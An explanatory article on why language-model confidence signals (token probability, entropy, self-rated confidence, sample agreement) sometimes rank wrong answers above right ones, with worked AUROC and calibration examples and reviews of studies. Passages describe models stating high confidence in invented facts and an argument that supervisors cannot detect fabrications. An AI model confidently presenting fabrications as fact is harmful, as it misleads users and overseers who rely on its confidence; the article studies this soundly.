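# Why Uncertainty Signals Sometimes Anti-Correlate with Correctness in Language Models

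## Confidence signals and what it means for one to be inverted

A large language model nearly always produces an answer when asked a question, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. People who build on these models therefore look for a number that distinguishes the two, such as the probability the model gave to the words it wrote, the model's own rating of its answer, or the agreement among several answers to the same question. Such a number is a confidence signal if it is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right, and an uncertainty signal if it is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong.

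These signals are usually higher for right answers, but in some documented cases wrong answers tend to get higher confidence. The signal is then inverted. It can be more harmful than no signal, because anyone who uses it to choose which answers to accept will favour wrong ones.

### How a model writes, and what can be read off

Language models work on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and setting it to zero amounts to greedy decoding.

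The cheapest signals come straight from these probabilities. If an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has $n$ tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

No term in this sum is above zero, so longer answers tend to score lower just for being longer. Dividing by $n$ gives the mean log-probability, and exponentiating the mean puts it back on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a total probability of 0.36 and a length-adjusted score of 0.60. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, used the length-adjusted version in a comparison of 80 models.

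Token entropy takes in the whole distribution instead of the chosen token alone:

$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and ten equally likely tokens give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats. High entropy means uncertainty, so negative entropy can be used as a confidence signal.

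Self-evaluation puts a question to the model about its own answer. For verbalized confidence, the prompt requests a number, usually from 0 to 100, and the user divides it by 100. That number is generated text like any other. P(True) avoids the written number. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with the proposed answer and asked whether that answer was (A) True or (B) False. They read off the probability of "(A)" as the next token. Where the choice is between the bare words, a model may spread its probability over several spellings, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the common variants of each word first. With $p_T$ and $p_F$ for the two totals, the normalised score is

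$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F}$$

Sampling-based confidence needs no access to probabilities and no opinion from the model, only repetition. The user asks the same question $K$ times at a temperature above zero, finds the most frequent answer $\hat a$, and takes its share:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{a_i = \hat a\}$$

This works when answers are single letters or numbers. In free text, "Paris" and "It is Paris" should count as the same answer, and semantic entropy handles this by grouping answers by meaning before computing an entropy over the groups:

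$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_{g} q_g \ln q_g$$

Here $q_g$ is the share of samples in group $g$. A second model usually groups the samples by judging whether one sentence implies another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) does this with five samples per question. If ten samples fall into groups of seven, two and one, agreement is 0.7 and semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats. If all ten mean the same thing, agreement is 1 and semantic entropy is zero, whether or not the shared answer is right.

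### Counting pairs

The standard test of a confidence signal is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve can be ignored here, because the area equals a simple count. Form every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer. Score a pair 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two tie, and 0 otherwise, then take the average. With $R$ for the set of right answers, $W$ for the wrong ones and $c$ for confidence:

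$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\left(\mathbf{1}\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{c_i = c_j\}\right)$$

Here are six invented answers, with two different signals attached to each.

| Answer | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.80 |
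| 6 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Three right and three wrong answers make nine pairs. Under signal A, answers 1 and 2 each outrank all three wrong answers, which gives 6 points. Answer 3 ranks below answer 4, ties with answer 5 and ranks above answer 6, which adds 1.5. The AUROC is 7.5 / 9, or 0.83.

Under signal B, answer 1 loses to answer 4 but beats answers 5 and 6, for 2 points. Answer 2 gets half a point from its tie with answer 6, and answer 3 gets nothing. That makes 2.5 / 9, or 0.28. Signal B is inverted, even though it puts two of the nine pairs in the proper order. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reads the scale in the same way: 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means that the signal systematically favours wrong answers. (With only a few wrong answers in a test, a figure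 below 0.5 can also be luck.)

### Overconfidence, no information, inversion

AUROC depends only on order. It is blind to whether the numbers themselves are believable, which is a matter of calibration: of the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ answers:

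$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A confidence signal can be badly calibrated and still rank answers perfectly. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of a respondent who states 100% confidence for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. The AUROC is 1, but if half the answers are wrong, the ECE is about 0.5. The respondent is overconfident, although the ranking is intact.

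An uninformative signal has an AUROC near 0.5. This can happen when a model gives every answer the same score, so that all pairs tie. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe in words what is going on inside another model. They asked each oracle to name a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. An oracle built on Gemma-2-9B gave its confidence as "100" on essentially all of 6,000 samples, and its AUROC was 0.500. Confidence can also be uninformative when a model answers most questions correctly. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma3-12B correctly answered 89.2% of the questions in ARC, a school science test, but its verbalized confidence had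 an AUROC of 0.509.

The stated confidence of the oracle built on Qwen3.6-27B was inverted. Its AUROC was 0.404, with a standard error of 0.007, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than correct ones. The oracle was also severely overconfident, with an ECE of 0.753. However, the token probability of those same answers had an AUROC of 0.835. The term "inverted" should therefore describe one signal, on one model and one set of questions, rather than the model as a whole.

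Rescaling the confidence values is a simple way to correct overconfidence, but it does not correct an inversion. If $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(c_i) > g(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i > c_j$, and ties remain ties. Every pair therefore keeps its score and the AUROC cannot change, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves in an appendix. For example, squaring is strictly increasing on numbers between 0 and 1. Squaring the values of signal B above lowers the average confidence from 0.73 to 0.55, much closer to the 50% of answers that are right, but leaves the AUROC at 0.28.

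Real calibration figures can look very reassuring for this reason. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* also tested Gemma3-1B on ARC, where its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.687. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to answers already marked right or wrong, cut this to 0.030. But the models below two billion parameters had AUROCs near 0.5, and rescaling their confidence did not make it any better at identifying errors. Torrielli and colleagues found that calibrators fitted on marked answers brought nearly every signal to a low ECE, including those that tended to be higher for wrong answers.

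Fitting an increasing curve to an inverted signal can easily produce a low ECE. The curve tends to flatten towards the average accuracy, and a signal that always equals the average accuracy has an ECE of zero. If the curve flattens completely, every pair is tied and the AUROC becomes 0.5. The signal then no longer tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones, but it can't distinguish between them either.

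Reversing the order does fix an inversion. Replacing each confidence $c$ in signal B with $1 - c$ swaps which answer ranks higher in every untied pair and raises the AUROC from 0.28 to 0.72. But detecting the inversion first requires answers marked right or wrong, and the inversion must persist on new questions. Otherwise, the reversal spoils a working signal.

### The usual case

Inversions contrast with many results in which models are more confident when they are right. In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model from late 2025, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test with up to ten options per question. The model got 7,306 right. Mean entropy over the options was 0.844 nats for right answers and 1.567 for wrong ones, and the mean probability of the top option was 0.554 for right answers and 0.249 for wrong ones. Sun also used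 a pair of thresholds on these two quantities to separate confident answers from the rest. The model was right on 89% of the 4,685 questions classed as confident and 43% of the others.

The direction of the gap is clear, but its size is somewhat suspect. For right answers, the reported entropy matches the reported negative log-probability of the correct option to six decimals, in both mean and standard deviation, which would be very unlikely for true entropies. The entropy column may instead hold the top option's negative log-probability, a different uncertainty signal. First-pass accuracy was also only 14% in history and 16% in law, and it rose to 75% and 66% when Sun asked the uncertain questions again. The low first scores look more like a fault in the first pass than a lack of knowledge. Nearly all the history and law questions fell on the uncertain side of the thresholds, so they probably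 widen the overall gap.

Self-evaluation can do very well on short factual questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions from TriviaQA. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. P(True), which they collected as a stated number in a second call because they had no access to token probabilities, had 0.920 and 0.959. Agreement with three further samples was weaker, at 0.765 and 0.790. Each model answered only 99 questions, with nine errors for DeepSeek and eight for Sonnet. Because AUROC compares every error with every correct answer, one more DeepSeek error made with top confidence could lower its score by about 0.1.

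Other studies rank the signals differently. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions, *The First Token Knows* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.820 for a signal taken from the first token of the answer, 0.793 for agreement in meaning among samples, and 0.700 for verbalized confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which signal looks better can depend on the measurement method, even when the answers are the same. There seems to be no fixed ranking, but all of these averages are well above 0.5.

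The same is true of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 17 tasks. Verbalized confidence from a single sample scored from 0.574 in law to 0.792 in business and engineering. Agreement between just two samples scored from 0.600 in history to 0.826 on competition mathematics. Each figure is an average over the three models, so one model could still have scored lower on a task than the average shows.

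The widest view comes from the 80-model comparison by Tao and colleagues, also on MMLU-Pro. Besides token probability and a stated number, they had another model grade how much hedging ("probably", "might") each answer contained. AUROC ran from about 0.50 to 0.79 for the stated number, from about 0.46 to 0.81 for token probability and from about 0.60 to 0.79 for hedging. Five of the models give an idea of the spread:

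| Model | Share right | Stated number | Token probability | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning mode | 0.829 | 0.750 | 0.809 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, base version | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.471 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.449 | 0.599 | 0.539 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.263 | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.760 |

The weakest models have high hedging scores partly because small models often ignored the requested format. The grading model tended to mark such responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong anyway. Tao and colleagues also dropped 17% of responses on average because their scripts could not extract an answer or a confidence from them.

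The few AUROCs below 0.5 belong to weak models or to base versions, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 got about a quarter of the questions right, and its two AUROCs, 0.495 and 0.486, are hard to distinguish from the 0.5 of an uninformative signal. The base version of Mistral-Small-3.1 answered more than half the questions correctly, but its token probability still tended to be slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

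## Token probability measures how expected the text is

Large language models first learn to predict the next token of existing text, and are then trained to follow instructions. The base version of Mistral-Small-3.1, whose token probability was slightly anti-correlated with correctness on MMLU-Pro, has had only the first kind of training. What a token probability means therefore depends first on how prediction training shapes it.

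### From training text to probabilities

During training, the software feeds the model a stretch of text and compares its probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model to make that token a little more probable. The penalty at each position, called the loss, is the negative log-probability of the actual token. Suppose the same context turns up many times, and token $j$ follows it a fraction $q_j$ of the time. If the model gives that token probability $p_j$, the average loss is

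$$-\sum_j q_j \ln p_j = -\sum_j q_j \ln q_j + \sum_j q_j \ln \frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when $p_j = q_j$ for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true.

Truth affects token probability indirectly. Most contexts are new, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and information about the world helps it do that. People also mostly write true things about subjects such as capitals and chemical elements. Token probability is therefore often a decent guide to correctness. But where most writers get something wrong, training on their text makes the wrong answer more probable.

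Take the question "What colour is the Sun when seen from space?" The right answer is white, though many people would say yellow. Suppose that 75% of the passages that answer it give yellow, 20% give white and 5% give orange, that each answer is a single token, and that the model has learned these frequencies exactly. Greedy decoding produces "yellow", which has a probability of 0.75, and the token entropy is 0.69 nats.

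If the same model is asked when a small footbridge opened, it gives the right year a probability of 0.40 and ten other years 0.06 each, because few passages mention the bridge. Greedy decoding produces the right year, and the entropy is 2.05 nats. The model's wrong answer about the colour of the Sun has nearly twice the probability of the right year, and the entropy for that question is a third as high. On a test made of these two questions, both signals have an AUROC of 0. Adding a question about the capital of France, which the model answers correctly with a probability of 0.97, raises the AUROC to 0.5. The model is the same in both tests, and its probabilities for the colour of the Sun match the training text perfectly.

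*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the probabilities of text would match the probabilities of events only if the training data consisted solely of faithful reports, with each event reported as often as it happens. But writers leave out ordinary events and repeat what others have written. The paper gives the example of a coin toss, where models commonly have a strong bias towards writing "Heads", which reflects how people write about coins, not how coins land.

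Token probability also depends on wording. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), base models scored grammatical sentences whose words ranged from common to rare. In every model, the log-probability per word fell steadily as the words became rarer, with an average drop of 2.58 between the most common and the rarest group. If those are natural logarithms, each word became about 13 times less probable, even though the sentences were equally grammatical. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, describes how an answer's probability splits among its written forms, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". A misconception with one standard phrasing can therefore look more probable than a truth that people phrase in several ways. Regular formats make tokens more predictable, which is one reason a model can write a fabricated citation with low entropy.

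Familiar associations also raise confidence in wrong answers. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) sorted factual questions by how strongly each question's subject and answer occur together. As the association grew stronger, the models' stated confidence and their agreement across ten runs both rose, even when the answers were wrong. Every error-detection method got worse, and in the group with the strongest associations most were barely better than random, which means they lost information but did not anti-correlate with correctness.

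### When the most probable output is a bad one

Machine translation researchers noticed the gap between probability and quality well before today's chatbots existed. Translation systems usually use beam search, which extends a few of the most probable partial translations and may miss the most probable complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the most probable complete translation. Each added token lowers the total probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

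For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most probable German translation under the model was empty. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with an exact search for the most probable translation. A translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and an empty translation has only one token, the end marker. A good translation of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of only about 0.012, so an immediate end marker with a probability of 0.02 is more probable. Much of the effect therefore comes from summing log-probabilities instead of averaging them.

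In open-ended writing, highly probable text can get low ratings for reasons other than length. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences to which a model had given widely different probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, which they called the likelihood trap. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one of similar length at −14 mostly repeated the prompt.

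The trap is real, but it is easy to overestimate how much it contributes to inverted confidence. The crowdworkers judged quality, not truth, and less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the turning point, so ordinary sampling rarely produces such text. Later work also ties the problem to open-ended prompts. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) searched for the most probable outputs of models from the LLaMA family and found that many were empty or just repeated the prompt. When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis that covers the same kind of experiment, concludes that the problem has not lessened as models have grown, but finds that the non-empty outputs of instruction-trained models are usually good.

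In mathematics, higher probability tends to go with correct reasoning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) drew solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B using a method that favours sequences with high total probability. These solutions were correct more often than ordinary samples, although maximising probability was not the best policy. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that the same technique can move probability onto correct solutions and yet reduce the accuracy of a majority vote by up to 18.5 percentage points, because it concentrates on a few dominant lines of reasoning.

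### Errors that drift towards likely text

Even a task with exactly one right answer leaves room for the pull of likely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, explain this with Bayes' rule. For an input $x$ and a possible output $y$,

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Suppose the task is to decode a message in which every letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. Only one sentence $y$ could have produced the coded message $x$, so $P(x \mid y)$ should be zero for all the others, and $P(y)$, the probability of the sentence as ordinary text, shouldn't matter. But a neural network only approximates the first factor. Several sentences keep some probability, and among them $P(y)$ favours the most ordinary one. (The argument concerns the problem the model has to solve. The network need not compute the two factors separately.)

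GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the right answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely. Its mistakes often replaced odd text with something more natural, such as "Annabeth" where the message mentioned "Annathon". It also counted 30 letters correctly but then answered 30 for a string of 29, a number that is much less common in text.

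Training since GPT-4 has reduced the effect but not removed it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1's decoding accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones.

Neither paper tested a confidence signal, but their results suggest that whether token probability is a good one depends on the questions. It should help when the right answer is also likely text, because probability and correctness then rise together. But if the right answer is strange, a wrong answer may well be more probable.

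### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) presents 817 questions for which likely text is often false. Some people answer these questions wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and superstitions. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

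The paper separates two kinds of error. One comes from poor learning. GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643, because it had not learned multiplication well enough. Better training should fix this. The other kind, which includes the mirror answer, is what the paper calls an imitative falsehood, a false statement that has a high likelihood in the training text. A model that predicts text better should produce more of these.

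The results at the time fitted this prediction. The largest models were generally the least truthful, and the best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. In a multiple-choice version, Lin and colleagues compared the likelihoods that each model gave to true and false reference answers. Most models scored below chance, and larger ones did worse. This is close to a direct measurement of false answers receiving higher likelihoods than true ones.

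However, the authors built the set to be hard. They tested a first batch of questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437, then used that experience to write the other 380. Some questions might therefore exploit a weakness that has nothing to do with misconceptions. But larger models did better on control questions that had the same syntax and no misconception, so odd phrasing probably doesn't fully explain the decline with size. Models released soon afterwards did better on the set, so the decline is best read as a finding about models of 2021.

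### Token entropy on TruthfulQA

A low score on TruthfulQA means that a model gives many false answers, but not that it is more confident in them than in its true ones. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that token entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 or 0.52 on TruthfulQA for all four models in the comparison. On that evidence, token entropy is barely better than chance at separating true answers from false ones, though the answers were supplied rather than written by the models.

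In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested answers that models wrote themselves and reported a similar average, which hid cases where wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones. In the figures below, an AUROC above 0.5 means wrong answers tended to have higher entropy, as they should.

| Test | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, overall | 0.520 | not given |
| 12 categories where entropy worked (163 answers) | 0.658 | 0.521–0.698 |
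| 12 categories where it was inverted (168 answers) | 0.395 | 0.335–0.502 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.622 | not given |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.537 | not given |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.490 | not given |
| FreshQA, questions on changing facts | 0.657 | 0.610–0.703 |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics, mean entropy | 0.706 | 0.635–0.772 |
| GSM8K, highest entropy of any token | 0.724 | 0.650–0.793 |

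Liu interprets the results to mean that the model is confidently wrong in half the categories and that two opposite effects cancel in the average. This is what the argument about misconceptions would lead us to expect, but the evidence is weak. The interval for the inverted group barely includes 0.5. The two groups cover 331 of the 790 questions, or about 14 per category, and some category scores are extreme, such as 1.000 for religion and 0.125 for education.

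Chance alone could produce such a split. With seven right and seven wrong answers, the AUROC of an uninformative signal has a standard deviation of about 0.16. Sorting 24 such categories into those above and below 0.5 would produce group averages of roughly 0.63 and 0.37. Liu's figures are 0.658 and 0.395. Liu held out one category at a time to guard against this, but results from the other 23 don't establish whether the signal is higher for right or wrong answers in the one held out. Liu concedes that fixing the groups in advance would have been better protection.

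The categories look even less stable when compared across models. If misconceptions about a subject such as education inverted the signal, we would expect the same category to be inverted in several models. The direction agreed only 42.9% of the time, which Liu describes as near chance. Models could have different misconceptions, but then a list of inverted categories from one model would be of little use for another.

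The differences between whole models rest on more data. An AUROC from 790 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the gap between 0.622 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.490 for the 14-billion one is unlikely to be chance. Liu suggests that alignment training makes the larger models uniformly fluent. But the smallest model is a Llama and the other two are Qwens, so the gap may reflect other differences between the families as well as size. Chance could explain the drop from 0.537 to 0.490 between the two Qwens, and 0.490 is too close to 0.5 to count as an inversion. Liu also ran all three models with their weights compressed to 4 bits, although an 8-bit check on Qwen3-4B changed its AUROC by only 0.009.

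How the answers are marked matters about as much as which model is used. Elsewhere in the paper, token entropy on TruthfulQA scores 0.571 when answers are marked by word overlap with reference answers, and 0.599 when a second language model marks them. Both intervals lie entirely above 0.5. The two methods marked 25.9% and 54.6% of the answers as correct, so they disagree on many of them. These results support the claim that token entropy is a poor guide on TruthfulQA, but they don't establish that it is inverted there.

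### Why mistakes in arithmetic look more uncertain

The contrast with GSM8K is much better supported. Qwen3-14B solved 84.4% of 500 problems, and the mean entropy of its wrong answers was 49% higher than that of its right ones. Entropy can therefore help identify many arithmetic mistakes, even though it is nearly useless for detecting popular misconceptions.

The likely reason is how errors are distributed in text. Suppose half the written answers to a problem are right and the other half are split evenly among five different mistakes. A model that learns these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.50 and each mistake 0.10, so any mistake it produces has a low probability. Now suppose everyone who gets the problem wrong makes the same mistake. The right and wrong answers then have a probability of 0.50 each, and if slightly more than half the writers are wrong, the mistake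 becomes the most probable answer.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this with small models trained on mathematical text that contained planted errors. A 26-million-parameter model solved 50.5% of problems when the errors in its training text were random and 36.1% when they followed a coherent false system. With coherent errors, models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when the ratio of correct to false training examples was 40 to 60, and in 90% when it was 20 to 80. The percentages won't carry over to the much larger models people use, but the experiment isolates the cause, which tests on finished models cannot do.

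A typical GSM8K problem also has its own combination of numbers, so there is often no popular wrong answer to repeat. If the model loses track of a step, it may give several digits similar probabilities as the next token, which raises entropy. For some FreshQA questions, few passages in the training text give the current answer, and there may be no dominant wrong answer either. That would fit FreshQA's AUROC of 0.657.

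Calculation errors can still have a high probability. GPT-4 counted 30 letters in a string of 29, and 30 is the more common number. A popular wrong method could also give a whole class of mathematical errors a high probability. The GSM8K result may have a simpler explanation, since response length alone had an AUROC of 0.849 and adding entropy improved it by only 0.002. Entropy may be high on the wrong answers largely because hard problems lead to long solutions, in which more can go wrong.

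## Self-evaluation that is more confident about wrong answers

In self-evaluation, a model judges its answer after writing it, with the finished answer as part of the input. Self-evaluation can therefore fail in ways that token probabilities, which are computed as the model writes the answer, do not.

### How a model rates an answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt, which contains the question, the answer options and the model's previous answer, followed by ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model processes all of this as text and predicts the name of a class.

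In this procedure, the model predicts which rating fits the text without looking up whether the answer is true. Anything that tends to accompany high ratings can therefore raise the number, such as a plausible answer, fluent wording, or a sign that someone has already settled on the answer. Knowledge of the subject can also affect the rating, because the model processes the question again and may recall relevant facts. Whether the rating ranks correct answers above wrong ones then depends on the questions. For example, the fact that a day on Venus is longer than its year sounds false, while an invented syndrome can sound ordinary. On a test made up of such cases, a model that rated only plausibility would have an AUROC near 0.

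*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce the confidence rating. One experiment took factual questions that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the prompt before the model rated its confidence. Confidence fell whether the replacement was the right answer or a different wrong answer of the same type. These parts therefore seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is true. Because the experiment used only questions the model had got wrong, it can't show how the ratings would rank right and wrong answers across a whole test.

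### High confidence in invented facts

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports the lowest AUROCs for verbalized confidence, 0.28 to 0.36 across four model families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). When asked how confident they were, the models expressed moderate confidence in correct answers and high confidence in fabrications.

The questions fall into five types. Some are about common facts, and others are about facts that sound false, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. Two types contain inventions, either plausible (a syndrome with a made-up name) or obvious (a treaty that never existed). The last type is unanswerable, such as when it will rain next Thursday. The models were most confident about the plausible inventions and less confident about the unanswerable questions.

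The range of 0.28 to 0.36 is hard to check because Mason and Anand state it in the abstract and introduction without giving the number of questions, results for individual models or a table. Their appendix lists the signals they recorded for each response, but the list does not include self-reported confidence. The 200 questions they describe in detail belong to a separate test of token entropy.

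That test used 200 questions and four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, giving 800 responses. Half of the questions were answerable, 80 of them about common facts and 20 about surprising ones. The other half were meant to provoke fabrication, with 25 questions each on fictional people or papers, fictional historical events, fabricated citations, and things no one could know. Token entropy had a pooled AUROC of 0.757. On five further models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

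However, these AUROCs compare answerable questions with unanswerable ones, not right answers with wrong ones. The models responded correctly 75.8% of the time, and declining to answer an unanswerable question counted as correct. That leaves about 194 errors. Even if all of them were on unanswerable questions, about 206 of the 400 responses to those questions would have been correct. If Mason and Anand scored self-reported confidence in the same way, a model that confidently pointed out that a syndrome does not exist would have contributed to the apparent inversion.

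Entropy was still useful for choosing which responses to check. Checking the 30% selected by entropy raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, compared with 87.6% when they were selected by length.

Mason and Anand report that entropy itself is lower for invented citations than for real ones. An invented reference only has to follow a predictable format, whereas a real one requires specific details that the model may be unsure of. This is plausible, but they give no AUROC for it, and their question list has 25 fabricated citations without a matching group of real ones. Their figure captions are also inconsistent about fabrications generally, since one describes high entropy for a plausible fabrication and another describes lower entropy for fabricated responses than for answerable questions. Looking up whether cited sources exist raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% when 30% of responses were checked,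 but lowered it from 81.7% to 81.1% when 10% were.

The same models do not show the inversion on ordinary trivia. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models, including the Llama and Mistral models from the entropy test, 524 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683, with Llama-3.1-8B highest. Small models are therefore not generally more confident when they are wrong, and the inversion that Mason and Anand report may depend on their mix of real and invented subjects.

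### What the impossibility argument can explain

Mason and Anand also argue mathematically that no one can reliably detect fabrication from a model's text alone. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In world B there is no such study, and an honest model declines to answer. Let $\pi(r \mid q)$ be the probability that the model gives response $r$ to question $q$, and suppose it should respond properly with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ in each world:

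$$\pi(\text{conclusion} \mid q) \ge 1-\epsilon, \qquad \pi(\text{decline} \mid q) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

The model receives the same question in both worlds, so its probabilities are the same in both. The two probabilities add up to at least $2(1-\epsilon)$, which is more than 1 whenever $\epsilon$ is below 0.5, so no model can meet both conditions.

A second theorem covers training and allows the model to use retrieved documents, from which it could work out which world it is in. If a fabrication takes too much effort to check, the model's supervisor sees the same question and response in both worlds and gives the same reward, so training gives the model no incentive to behave differently between them. Extra supervisors do not help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

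Mason and Anand verified the core steps in Lean, a proof-checking language, so the remaining doubt is about how well the assumptions match real models. The first theorem assumes the same model exists in both worlds, but a model trained in a world where the study exists might have read about it, and would then have different weights.

More importantly, the argument implies that confidence would be uninformative, not inverted. If right and wrong answers look alike to a checker throughout a test, any confidence computed from the text has the same distribution for both, so its AUROC is 0.5.

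A stated rating is text, so an AUROC of 0.28 would mean that the text does contain information about correctness. Reversing the rating would give an AUROC of 0.72, close to the 0.757 for entropy. Other signals from the text also did better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.63 for response length and up to 0.70 for combinations of features.

Mason and Anand's informal explanation fits an inversion better. They suggest that training rewards fluent text, and that inventions are easy to write fluently, while a real but obscure fact requires details the model rarely saw. If the model's self-ratings follow fluency, it will rate inventions higher than obscure facts. Mason and Anand do not test this separately.

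### Three exam answers and six frontier models

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested newer models on a task that also had plausible wrong answers. The task used three handwritten exam answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?", written by a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Each model had to match the answers to the writers and state its confidence in each match from 0 to 100. Stereotypes about age pointed to the wrong matches, because the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer and the 45-year-old the most casual one, which was about hockey tickets.

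Lee measured the correlation $r$ between confidence and correctness. With a share $a$ of right answers, a standard deviation $s$ of confidence, and mean confidences $\bar c_R$ and $\bar c_W$ for right and wrong answers,

$$r = \frac{\bar c_R - \bar c_W}{s}\sqrt{a(1-a)}$$

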